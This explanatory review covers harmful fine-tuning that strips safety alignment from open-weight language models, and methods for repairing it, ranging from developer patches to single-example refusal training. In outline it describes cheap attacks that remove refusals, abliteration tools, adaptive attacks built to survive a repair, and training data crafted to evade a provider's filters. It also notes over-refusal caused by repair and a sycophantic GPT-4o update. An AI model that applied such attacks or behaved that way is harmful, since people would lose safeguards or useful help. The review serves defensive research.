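# Repairing open-weight language models after harmful fine-tuning, and how the delay before repair affects evaluation

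## Harmful fine-tuning and what it means to repair a model

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that removes or weakens a large language model's safety behaviour. It can be a deliberate attack, or it can happen by accident when someone adapts a model to an ordinary task. Repair, which many papers call realignment or recovery, is any later change that restores safe behaviour. The problem is most acute for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because their developers cannot recall the copies. Researchers have studied both the damage and its repair since the autumn of 2023, but they have mostly tested repairs straight after the attack. It is much less clear how well repair works on a copy that other people have had for months.

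### Open weights and safety alignment

A language model consists largely of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what text it produces for a given input. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that such models are usually not fully open source, because most developers hold back the training code and data. It also notes that nobody can withdraw every copy of published weights, and that a developer who issues a corrected version cannot make users adopt it.

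Pretraining on a very large body of text gives a model general knowledge, some of it about harmful subjects. Safety alignment then teaches the model to decline harmful requests and otherwise behave safely. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment as a routing problem, in which the model already represents harmful content internally and alignment connects those representations to refusal instead of compliance. If this is right, the underlying knowledge remains in the model after alignment.

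Developers mostly use two kinds of training to make a model safe. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies requests paired with good answers, and training adjusts the weights to make each successive piece of the good answer more probable. For safety, the request is harmful and the good answer is usually a refusal. In preference training, the developer supplies two answers to the same request and marks one as better. A common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and measures both against a frozen reference copy of the model to keep the trained model from drifting too far. Neither method requires the "good" answer to be safe, so an attacker can train a model to comply with harmful requests using the same software that its developer used to train it to refuse them.

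Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources that such training needs. It leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small update, which is the product of two thin matrices. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, used updates of rank 16, meaning that the shorter side of each thin matrix is 16 numbers long. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, that leaves 131,072 numbers to train instead of about 16.8 million. The user can then merge the update into the original weights, so the model takes no extra computation to run.

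### How little training it takes

*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists five papers from between 4 October and 9 November 2023 showing that fine-tuning can remove safety alignment. The attacks needed little data or money from the start. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that one group needed roughly 100 examples, and that another undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Zhang and colleagues later used LoRA and only 13 harmful examples to sharply raise the share of unsafe answers in three of the four models they tested. The fourth, Google's Gemma 2, resisted every supervised method but not a form of preference training.

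The attack dose is the amount of harmful training a model receives, measured in examples or training steps. Huang and colleagues varied the dose for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that they had aligned themselves. They fine-tuned it to classify the sentiment of sentences, with increasing shares of harmful examples in the data. As the share grew, the model gave harmful answers more often, but its accuracy on the sentiment task hardly changed, so a user who checked only that accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

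Fine-tuning on harmless data can do similar damage, but does not always. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned aligned models on 100 examples with no harmful content. The models then gave unsafe answers to up to 85.7% of harmful requests, up from near zero, while their accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. In the sentiment experiment, training on only harmless data left the model about as safe as before. The settings probably explain much of the difference. Huang and colleagues chose a low learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) partly because it did not make the model much more harmful, and labelling sentiment is a far narrower task than the general instruction-following that Guo and colleagues trained on.

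A model can therefore exist in three states: the original model, with its alignment intact; the attacked model, after deliberate or careless harmful fine-tuning; and the repaired model.

### Before release, during fine-tuning, and after it

A defender can intervene at three points. Before release, a developer can filter harmful material from the pretraining text, or align the model in a way meant to withstand later training. During fine-tuning, whoever runs the training can screen the data, mix in safety examples or limit how far the weights move. After fine-tuning, the remaining option is to repair the model. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, describe one such repair as treating fine-tuning as reversible damage, though whether the damage is reversible is an empirical question.

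Repair is needed because protecting models before release has a poor record. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models, five of them with special defences, to nine kinds of tampering. They scored the answers on StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 to 1 that rates how far an answer complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing it is. For every model, at least one attack pushed the score above 0.74 while lowering accuracy on a general-knowledge test by no more than a tenth. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) followed 72 runs of harmful training on defended models. In most runs the defence only delayed the harmful behaviour, which is a reason to distrust good results from short tests.

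A deliberate attacker with a private copy of a model will not apply safeguards during fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues argue more broadly that defences during and after fine-tuning both depend on central control, which nobody has over public weights. This objection holds for a developer who hopes to reach every copy, but less so for a company that downloads someone else's model and repairs it before use, the case that Zhang and colleagues study, because the company controls the only copy it needs to repair.

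Even providers with full control have usually not realigned a model after each customer's fine-tuning because, according to Huang and colleagues, doing so takes too much computing and may undo the customization the customer wanted. Many newer methods try to reduce one or both of these problems. *SLDR* (2026) sorts them into four families: those that restore selected parts of the weights, those that roll back or prune weights, those that retrain on very little safety data, and those that intervene only while the model is running.

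### Measuring the damage and the repair

The usual measure of damage is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of declining:

ASR = harmful requests answered ÷ harmful requests tested

To calculate ASR, researchers must decide which responses count as answers, and their methods differ. Guo and colleagues have another language model judge whether each response is unsafe. Zhang and colleagues ask each model 1,900 unsafe questions and take a majority vote of three judge models, whose verdicts had 0.84 agreement with human annotators on a sample. Other groups rate harmfulness on a five-point scale or search the response for particular strings of text. An ASR of 20% in one paper and 30% in another may therefore describe equally safe models. Changes within a single experiment that uses the same questions and judge are much easier to interpret.

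A second measure, utility, is performance on harmless tasks such as mathematics problems or reading comprehension, and a repair should preserve it. To express how much of the damage a repair has undone, one can compute a recovery fraction:

recovery fraction = (attacked ASR − repaired ASR) ÷ (attacked ASR − original ASR)

A value of 0 means the repair achieved nothing, and a value of 1 means it restored the original level. The numbers in the following example are invented.

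| Model (invented numbers) | ASR | Utility score | Harmless requests refused | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4% | 70 | 3% | – |
| Attacked | 84% | 69 | 1% | 0 |
| Repaired | 12% | 67 | 5% | 0.90 |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0 | 100% | 1.05 |

The attack raised the ASR by 80 percentage points and the repair lowered it by 72, so the recovery fraction is 72 ÷ 80, or 0.90. The fraction is not very informative when the attack had little effect. Suppose an attack raised the ASR only from 4% to 6%, and the repaired model came out at 8%. The recovery fraction would be −1, even though the attack and the repair each changed the ASR by only two points. This can happen in practice. Zhang and colleagues found that some realignment methods made Gemma 2 less safe after attacks that had barely affected it. Evaluators therefore need to report the raw rates alongside the fraction.

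The last row of the table shows a worse problem. A model that refuses every request has a perfect ASR and a recovery fraction above 1, but it is useless and should not count as repaired. Milder over-refusal occurs in real models. In one experiment in *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), a fine-tuned model came to refuse 100% of harmful prompts, while its score for wrongly refusing safe ones rose from 2.8 to 15.6. Ordinary fine-tuning caused that change, but *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) lists over-refusal and lost utility among the known side effects of repair as well. A test of repair therefore needs harmless requests that sound dangerous, in addition to harmful requests and utility tasks.

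Utility matters to the attacker too. When Hossain and colleagues tuned an attack on Qwen3-8B for harmfulness alone, the model's accuracy on the general-knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. It complied with harmful requests but had lost much of the ability that would make its compliance dangerous. Repairing a model this damaged would be weak evidence that a method can repair one that is still capable.

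### Three meanings of repair

Most tests of repair check whether the model refuses harmful requests again. Restoring refusals may require very little. Guo and colleagues report that a fixed refusal-style prefix can cut the attack success rate by 50% without changing the weights. Whatever the attack put into the weights must therefore still be there.

Removing harmful knowledge is more ambitious. Huang and colleagues separate two effects of an attack. The model becomes worse at predicting the safe answers from its alignment data, and better at predicting harmful answers, including ones that the attacker never showed it. A repair can reverse the first effect and leave the second. Antidote is meant to reverse the second by setting to zero the weights it identifies as harmful. The ASR alone cannot show whether such a repair worked, because a model that cannot answer a harmful request gets the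 same score as one that refuses. Keeping the knowledge out from the beginning appears to work better, though a defender repairing a model that has already learned it no longer has that option. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering harmful examples from the training data can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences that developers add later, though it may reduce useful abilities.

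Repair can also mean making a second attack harder. Harmful fine-tuning of an already repaired model is called a re-attack, and a model that refuses perfectly after repair may still fail after fine-tuning on another 13 examples. A related danger is an adaptive attacker, who knows the repair method and designs the original attack to survive it. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) describes an edit to the weights that restored refusals in four attacked models. On one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, the edit was less effective after ordinary changes to the attacker's training settings, and it failed against an adaptive attack. Success against a standard attack is therefore weak evidence that a repair will work against an adaptive one.

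Which of these goals matter depends on how the repaired model is released. If a company offers it only through its own website, restoring refusals may be enough, since users cannot retrain the model. If the company publishes the repaired weights, anyone can attack them again, so the repair must also make the model resistant to further harmful fine-tuning.

### Repair delay

Repair delay is the elapsed time, or the amount of intervening training, between the end of an attack and the start of repair. Experimenters usually repair a model immediately after attacking it, then measure the result. Outside the laboratory, an attacked copy may pass between several owners, who may train it further before anyone recognizes the damage. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own design, which alternates one attack with one repair, whereas different people might attack a real model several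 times before anyone repairs it. Storage alone should not change a model's weights, but further training might, and a defender cannot learn how much from a recovery fraction measured after an immediate repair.

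## Who can repair an open-weight model once it is public

To repair a model, someone must be able to change the copy that people use. The developer of an open-weight model cannot change copies on other people's machines, but some organizations can change the copies they run. The possible defenders are the developer, a platform that hosts modified copies, a company that vets a third-party model before deploying it, and a provider of fine-tuning services. They hold different weights and data and face different attackers, so a repair that works well for one may be useless to another.

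### Control over every copy, or over one

A deployer can repair its own copy of an open-weight model even if it had no say over the harmful fine-tuning, because repair requires only control of that copy. Zhang and colleagues advise service providers to consider realigning untrusted models before deployment. Hossain and colleagues object that repair presupposes central control, but they and Zhang and colleagues can both be right, because the objection concerns what a developer can enforce on every copy.

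The attackers also differ. In their benchmark, TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the attacker has full access to the weights and uses whatever modification works best. If such an attacker keeps the model for private use, no defender can repair it. Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who publishes a harmful model for others to use. Repairing that model protects the people who would otherwise have used it unchanged.

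### The original developer

The developer has the original weights and usually the data and methods that made the model safe, which is nearly everything it needs for a good repair except access to the damaged copies. It can download a modified model that someone has posted publicly, but not one kept on a private machine, and it will rarely have the data used in the attack.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models to show why a developer cannot recall an open-weight release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model that it served from its own computers. Outside evaluators found that the new version was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Users did not have the weights, so they could not keep the faulty version running.

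OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, by contrast, is an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. If a similar fault were found in it, OpenAI could stop distributing the model and publish a better one, but copies already downloaded would still work. Casper and colleagues accept that withdrawing a model can make it much harder to obtain, but they know of no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies.

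The developer cannot easily find those copies either. A company that serves a closed model can check who its customers are and watch for misuse, but nobody can monitor open-weight copies centrally. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes the spread of open-weight models as irreversible. It concludes that a worst-case risk assessment must cover the harm a model could do after malicious fine-tuning. Such an assessment is most useful before release, while the developer can still withhold the weights.

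A corrected version can still help people who want a safe model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. Others may have damaged a model by accident and would welcome a fix. Someone who removed the safeguards on purpose has no reason to install the corrected version, and can download it and attack it too.

The developer could also publish a ready-made patch for other people's modified models. *Safety Direction Adapter* proposes such a patch, which strengthens a direction in the model's internal activity that is linked to refusal. The paper also warns that publishing the patch is risky, because an attacker who knows that direction can use it to weaken refusal instead.

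### Whether corrections reach modified copies

There seems to be no published measurement of how often the owners of modified models adopt a safety fix from the original developer. The way fine-tuning works suggests that fixes will not spread by themselves. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and inherits the parent's weaknesses. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) gives an example: adversarial prompts optimized against a pretrained model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts optimized against an unrelated model. A later correction to the parent does not reach the fine-tuned model, which by then has its own weights. Its owner would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected parent or repair the fine-tuned model separately.

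The closest evidence on adoption comes from software projects that use pretrained models. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi et al., 2026) compared successive releases of 323 open-source projects. The models changed in 406 of 2,814 comparisons (14%), about a third as often as the software libraries in the same projects. Developers mostly added models, usually to gain new functions, and seldom replaced old ones. The study doesn't separate safety fixes from other changes, and it covers projects that load models, not people who publish modified ones. But if developers rarely change their models for any reason, they are unlikely to adopt safety fixes promptly.

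Many models also stay in use after a public warning. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public code for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged by January 2026. They found 3,757 (22.1%) in at least one project and identified 419 models that other people had fine-tuned from flagged ones. One flagged sentiment classifier had over 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 code repositories.

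These flags concern files that can run malicious code and models with backdoors, not models that fail to refuse harmful requests, so they are only an analogy for lost safety alignment. A count taken at one moment also cannot show how many developers stopped using a model after the warning.

### Platforms that host modified copies

A platform such as Hugging Face stores the weights of every modified model that users upload, and often those of the original too. Sometimes it also has the attack data. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026), a survey of models whose safeguards were deliberately removed, counts 178 malicious datasets on Hugging Face. A platform could in principle repair the models it hosts, but researchers have documented only scans, warnings and removals. People looking for a model without safeguards would have little interest in a repaired one, and the uploader could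 post the attacked version again.

Between January 2024 and early March 2026, 10a Labs found 3,471 original "uncensored" models on Hugging Face and 8,164 repackaged copies, an average of 2.4 per original. Repackagers compress a model so that it runs on ordinary computers, then post the result under their own accounts. Until late 2025, producers made about 89 new originals a month. Then a tool called Heretic reduced the work to a single command, and over the next four and a half months the rate rose to about 338 a month.

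Heretic suppresses the model's internal refusal direction (abliteration) instead of fine-tuning the model, so the totals cover more than harmful fine-tuning. They are also approximate, because 10a Labs had a language model sort the repositories and did not check its accuracy against human judgement.

A platform will struggle to find these models unless their owners advertise them. 10a Labs found them largely by searching for telltale words in names and descriptions. Platforms can check files on a large scale: the database that Nguyen and colleagues used had 4 million scans of 1.4 million repositories by April 2025. But those scans look for malicious code and backdoors, and a model that has merely lost its refusals contains neither. To detect such a model, a platform would probably have to run it and give it harmful requests, which takes much more computing than scanning a file.

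Removing a model from Hugging Face does not remove copies held elsewhere. An account called Triangle104 had posted 936 of the repackaged copies, and its profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs finished collecting data. 10a Labs reports that copies of those models persist elsewhere, but it does not count them or measure how long models stay available.

More detailed figures exist for image generators. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) identified 23,947 text-to-image models tailored to uses that the major hubs prohibit or restrict, most of them sexual. About 41% had copies on more than one hub. About 12% remained accessible through CivArchive, an archive site that publishes no content policy, after their original platform had banned them. Wang and colleagues describe the 12% in two ways, so it could be a share of all the models (about 2,900) or of those listed on CivArchive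 (about 1,000). Civitai, the hub with the most such models, tightened its policy on 23 April 2025, and a mass migration to CivArchive followed the next day. Modified language models may spread differently, because the demand for them and the rules about them differ.

Platforms can still affect how easily people obtain a model. Three accounts posted 52% of the repackaged language models, whereas 61% of the people who made original models published only one. 10a Labs infers that changes at a few repackagers would affect far more copies than action against individual producers. But one of those three accounts was Triangle104, so the benefit may be limited if its models did survive elsewhere. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue that obstacles to obtaining image and video generators reduce harm even when they cannot prevent it. That is a good reason for platforms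 to remove harmful models, but it does not put platforms in a good position to repair those models.

### A company vetting a third-party model

A company that downloads a model to build a product is in a better position, because it holds the attacked weights and decides which version its users get, but it doesn't know the model's history. The defender that Zhang and colleagues describe knows neither the attack method nor the attack data, and may not know whether there was an attack. It has to repair against many kinds of harm at once, so they drew safety examples from 19 categories in their experiments.

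*Safety Direction Adapter* describes the company's decision in more detail. The company has a fine-tuned model, no record of how its maker trained it, and too little time or money to repeat the full safety training. It can ship the model, withhold it or patch it. To patch it, the company identifies the original model and, before putting the fine-tuned model into service, applies a patch that someone has prepared from that original. The original is usually still available for download, so the company can also use it as a reference when testing. The method is meant to restore only some of the model's safety, so the company must be willing to withhold a model that is still unsafe after the patch.

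This procedure depends on knowing where the model came from. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* points out that model-sharing platforms let uploaders name a model's parent but don't require it, and no mechanism verifies what they enter. Missing information may be a smaller problem than false or incomplete information, which is harder to spot. 10a Labs established the origin of the base model for all but 6.3% of its entries.

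Few people trace a model's ancestry far enough back to notice harmful training in an earlier generation. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish models and 95 who use them in software. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users looked beyond a model's immediate parent. If the harmful training took place two generations back, the immediate parent is already damaged, and a company that compares its model with that parent as the safe reference may find little difference and conclude that nothing is wrong.

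A model's description is also a poor guide to its safety. *Safety Direction Adapter* compares public models fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, with the aligned version on a 100-point safety score. One scored 14 points lower and another 6 points higher. A model labelled "abliterated", which should mean that someone had removed its refusals, lost only about 2 points. The company therefore has to test the model itself. Many developers seem to skip even more basic checks. Nguyen and colleagues analysed how software projects load flagged models and found no sign in the recurring code patterns that developers verified a model's provenance.

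As long as the company keeps the repaired weights private, outsiders can reach the model only through prompts, so the repair has to withstand persistent prompting but not further fine-tuning. *Safety Direction Adapter* uses fixed test prompts and leaves out automated searches for prompts that work, so its results are weak evidence of how well the repair would hold up against a determined user. The original attacker may also have prepared the model so that its harmful behavior survives repair.

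The company also has no reliable way to learn the repair delay. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that attribution becomes harder each time someone downloads, changes and re-uploads a model, so the company may not be able to find out what happened between the attack and its own download.

### Providers of fine-tuning services

A provider of fine-tuning services has the most complete information. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a customer uploads training data and the provider trains the model, hosts it and returns its answers. The provider therefore holds the original weights, the customer's data and the fine-tuned weights, while the customer never receives a copy of the model. An attack on an OpenAI model through such a service, cited in the paper, needed only 10 harmful examples and cost less than $0.20.

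A provider may fail to recognize attack data even when it has the data. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes attacks through a fine-tuning service as detectable and revocable by the provider, but Hossain and colleagues point to training data crafted to make a model harmful without triggering the provider's filters. The provider can also test the finished model, and it can repair the model or stop serving it whenever a problem appears. The customer might respond with a new dataset or a new account, but the provider controls the next model too. Any repair must still preserve the behaviour that the customer paid for.

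Of the four defenders, the fine-tuning provider most closely matches the published experiments. It can repair a model as soon as training ends, before anyone trains it further, much as researchers repair a model immediately after attacking it. The experiments' recovery figures are therefore most relevant to this provider and less reliable for a company that downloads a model with an unknown history.

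The provider's advantages last only while it keeps the weights to itself. If it fine-tunes an open-weight model and lets the customer download the result, it has no more control over the customer's copy than the original developer has.

### What repair can achieve for each defender

None of these defenders can repair a copy that an attacker keeps private. The table shows what each defender can do for the copies it has access to.

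| Defender | What it usually holds | Copies it can repair | What the attacker can do next | What repair can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Original weights and safety training data; attacked weights only if someone posts them | Its own releases from now on | Keep the attacked copy, or attack the corrected release | A safer version for people who choose to adopt it |
| Hosting platform | Weights that users upload; occasionally attack data | Files on its own site | Upload the model again, or move to another platform | Little more than removal, which makes a model harder to obtain |
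| Company vetting a third-party model | Attacked weights; the original too, if it can identify it; no attack data | The copy it deploys | Send harmful prompts; retrain the model only if the company publishes the weights | Safer behaviour for the company's own users |
| Fine-tuning provider | Original weights, the customer's data and the fine-tuned weights | Every model it trains and keeps on its servers | Send harmful prompts, or submit new training data | Safer behaviour from the first use, with further repairs when needed |

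## Repair by further training on safe examples

The simplest way to repair an attacked model is to train it further on harmful requests paired with safe answers. Anyone who has the attacked weights can do this, even if they know nothing about the attack. Published results range from complete recovery with a single example to repairs that made a model less safe. Differences in data, attack and scoring probably explain much of this range. Some of the fastest recoveries may depend more on the form of the safe answers than on their content.

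### Two training objectives

Supervised repair is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a harmful request x and a safe answer y. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is a sum over the tokens of the answer:

supervised loss = −Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the next token of the safe answer, given the request and the tokens before it. The formula does not include the harmful answer, which becomes less likely only because probability shifts from it to the safe answer.

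The preference version, DPO, needs a harmful answer as well. If y⁺ is the safe answer and y⁻ the harmful one, then

DPO loss = −log σ( β log [p(y⁺|x) ÷ p_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [p(y⁻|x) ÷ p_ref(y⁻|x)] )

where p_ref is the probability under the frozen reference model, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes. At the start the trained model and the reference are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that training makes the refusal 100 times more likely than it was and the harmful answer 100 times less likely. The loss then falls to about 0.34. Only the gap between the two ratios counts, so training can also reduce the loss by making the harmful answer rarer, without making that particular refusal likely.

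In their repair experiments, Zhang and colleagues use the model from the start of training as the reference, which in a repair is the attacked model. Staying close to this reference helps preserve utility, but it is also the model that the defender wants to change.

### From fifty examples to one

Very little safe data can be enough to make a model start refusing again. Guo and colleagues broke the alignment of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by fine-tuning them on 100 harmless examples, then brought the attack success rate (ASR) back to 0% with 10 safety examples. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

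The repair restored refusals but not lost knowledge. In one version of Llama, the 5,000 examples had cut the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.5 to 30.6, and the repair raised it by only about two points. In another version, the repair itself lowered a reading-comprehension score by 10.6 points. Because the damage came from harmless data, these results do not show how many examples a defender needs after a deliberate attack.

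*Safety at One Shot*, from January 2026, tests repair after deliberate attacks using only one training example. In it, a user asks how to bypass system security checks, and the answer is a short refusal that tells the user to follow security guidelines. The researchers trained each attacked model on this example for ten epochs (passes over the data) at a learning rate of 0.00002.

### How the method chooses its example

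The researchers started from 256 harmful instructions in 11 categories and had Llama-2-7B-Chat write a refusal for each. They then treated the choice among them as an optimization problem with two levels. At the lower level, the attacked model trains on the selected example, which produces a candidate repaired model. At the upper level, the method scores that candidate and looks for the selection with the lowest score:

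score = KL(original ‖ repaired) on harmful requests + KL(attacked ‖ repaired) on ordinary tasks + λ‖w‖²

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two models' probabilities are and is zero when they agree. The repaired model should therefore behave like the original on harmful requests and like the attacked model on ordinary tasks, because the attacked model has also learned the customer's task. The list w contains a 1 for each selected example and a 0 for every other. If the method may select only one example, the final ‖w‖² is always 1, so the last term can affect the choice only if the search allows fractional entries along the way.

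A fine-tuning provider could run this search. A company vetting a third-party model would lack the attack data, but it may not need to search, since the main experiments use the same example for every model and attack.

The search also seems to matter less than training on some refusal. In one comparison, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0.0% to 95.2%. Three general refusals brought it down to between 0.0% and 0.3%. Refusals about particular topics were less effective, leaving an ASR of 0.6% for illegal activity and 16.4% for malware, though even the malware example reversed 83% of the increase.

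### Results after deliberate attacks

The main test attacked three models with 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs. A classifier then judged whether each model's responses to requests from two benchmarks, HEx-PHI and AdvBench, were harmful. The recovery fractions below were calculated from the reported rates.

| Model | Original ASR | Attacked ASR | Repaired ASR | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
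| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 1.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% | 1.02 |

All three fractions are above 1, so the repaired models answered fewer harmful requests than the originals did. But a fraction above 1 does not make a model safe. Mistral, which has the highest fraction, still answers about one harmful request in six after repair, because the original model was weak at refusing them.

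A fraction above 1 can also be a sign of over-refusal. The paper's utility tests cover database queries, school mathematics, dialogue summaries, general knowledge and open-ended chat. The repair barely lowered scores on the specialized tasks. For instance, when the researchers mixed 100 harmful examples into database training, Llama scored 97.3 on database queries before the repair and 97.1 after. But none of these tests consists of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous.

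The method also worked against other kinds of attack. One attack trained the models to see themselves as absolutely obedient agents, and the repair lowered Llama's rate from 84.5% to 0.0%. Another, which was closer to an adaptive attack, included the repair example's question in its training data with a harmful answer, and the repaired rates were almost the same as in the table. The hardest case was an attack whose harmful answers ended in a misleading suffix, where the repair lowered Mistral's rate only to 22.8%, just below its original rate. The paper reports similar recoveries after attacks with hidden triggers and after training on up to 1,000 harmful examples.

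Adding more safety examples barely improved safety, and performance on the database task began to fall. The researchers therefore recommend using just one.

### Why one example might be enough

The paper's explanation concerns the gradient, which describes how the loss changes with each weight and so determines which way training moves the weights. For each weight matrix, the researchers broke the gradient from a single refusal into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. If σᵢ is the strength of pattern i, the share of the gradient's energy in the strongest k patterns is

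share(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) ÷ (sum of all σᵢ²)

In the four open models examined, the 20 strongest patterns in the gradient held between 86% and 95% of its energy, although a weight matrix in such a model allows for thousands of patterns. Such a gradient is called low-rank. If repair needs movement in only a few directions, a small amount of data may be enough to specify them.

Some of this concentration arises because the gradient of a weight matrix for a single training example is a sum of one pattern per token, so a short request and a short refusal cannot produce many patterns. The paper reports no comparable figures for short harmless examples, which would show how much of the effect is specific to safety.

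The directions in the gradient from a single general refusal overlapped strongly with those in the average gradient over the whole candidate set (0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap). One refusal therefore pushes the model in much the same directions as many would. The researchers also built a weight edit from only the 20 strongest patterns, which restored the original level of safety. On Llama 2, scaling the edit by less than 0.8 left the ASR relatively high, while scaling it by more than 1.2 made the model refuse harmless queries.

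The paper also states that the main safety directions are nearly opposite to the harmful gradients, which would explain why a small update can cancel a large attack. However, the paper does not report measuring the angle between them, so the claim remains a hypothesis.

A mathematical result accompanies the experiments. If the loss surface curves sharply in only about r directions, and if its slope is always steep enough relative to the remaining loss, then the number of training steps needed is at most proportional to

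r × (ℓ ÷ μ) × log(initial excess loss ÷ target excess loss)

where ℓ is the largest curvature and μ describes how steep the slope must be. The number of weights in the model does not appear. This fits the finding that versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten epochs. But the theorem assumes the low rank that it is meant to exploit, and it only concerns how quickly training reduces its own loss. It cannot show that a model which has learned one refusal will refuse other requests.

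### Cost and utility compared with other methods

*Safety at One Shot* also compares its method with seven others on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The SQL column gives the score for database queries, the customer's task here. The last column gives the computing time each method added to ordinary fine-tuning.

| Method | When it acts | ASR | SQL | MMLU | Extra GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.0% | 14.9 | 45.81 | – |
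| None (after fine-tuning) | – | 15.4% | 99.4 | 45.78 | – |
| Vaccine | Before fine-tuning | 14.6% | 99.4 | 45.10 | 1.09 |
| Lisa | During | 12.0% | 94.3 | 44.58 | 0.20 |
| BackdoorAlign | During | 6.9% | 91.5 | 43.19 | 0.21 |
| ConstrainedSFT | During | 3.3% | 98.5 | 45.26 | 0.25 |
| STAR-DSS | During | 0.0% | 99.0 | 45.70 | 2.45 |
| Antidote | After | 10.8% | 92.5 | 44.13 | 0.04 |
| DirectionAlign | After | 2.1% | 96.8 | 44.94 | 1.33 |
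| One safety example | After | 0.0% | 99.4 | 45.76 | 0.02 |

Training on the single example matches or beats every other method on safety and time. It took 0.02 hours, a little over a minute, which presumably covers the training but not the search for the example. STAR-DSS was the only other method to reach 0.0%, and it took more than 100 times as long.

Most of these methods, though, act before or during fine-tuning, so they are not repairs. The only competing repairs are Antidote, which prunes weights, and DirectionAlign, which resets some weights to their aligned values.

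The comparison also starts from mild damage, since database training, which included no harmful examples, had raised the ASR only to 15.4%. The table therefore does not show how the methods would rank after an attack that raised it to 95%. The paper gives evidence of that kind elsewhere for the single example, but not for Antidote or DirectionAlign.

The researchers also tried the method on GPT-4.1, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They used ten safe examples because the service requires at least that many. After an attack with 100 harmful examples, training on these ten reduced the attack success rate from 96.4% to 0.0%.

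### Six repairs against six attacks

In an April 2026 study, a different group, Zhang and colleagues, found repair much less reliable. They attacked four models with six fine-tuning methods, then used the same six methods to repair two of them, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B. They tested every pairing of attack and repair method, for a total of 36 combinations per model for each of two repair datasets.

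Four of the six methods are supervised. LoRA, QLoRA and AdaLoRA learn low-rank updates. QLoRA stores the frozen model at lower precision to save memory, and AdaLoRA gives larger updates to the weight matrices that matter more. IA3 learns only a few vectors that rescale the model's internal signals. The other two methods, DPO and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), use preferences. ORPO needs no reference model and adds a preference term to the ordinary supervised loss.

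ORPO was the most effective method for attacks and DPO for repair. On Llama, DPO reduced unsafe answers the most after every attack except those that used LoRA or QLoRA. It also took the longest to train and, on the better repair dataset, reduced utility the most of the six methods. The other repair methods had roughly similar effects on models attacked with LoRA, QLoRA, AdaLoRA or ORPO.

Some repairs made the models less safe. The IA3 and DPO attacks had raised Llama's share of unsafe answers only from 35% to 52% and 41% respectively, and repair sometimes raised it further. Repair did harm more widely on Gemma. Only the ORPO attack had damaged Gemma badly, raising its share of unsafe answers from 2% to 80%, and repair with LoRA, QLoRA, DPO or ORPO undid part of that damage. The other attacks left little to repair, and training with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO after them made Gemma less safe.

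A company that doesn't know whether anyone has attacked its model should test the model before repairing it. Repairing every downloaded model as a precaution could weaken the ones that were safe to begin with.

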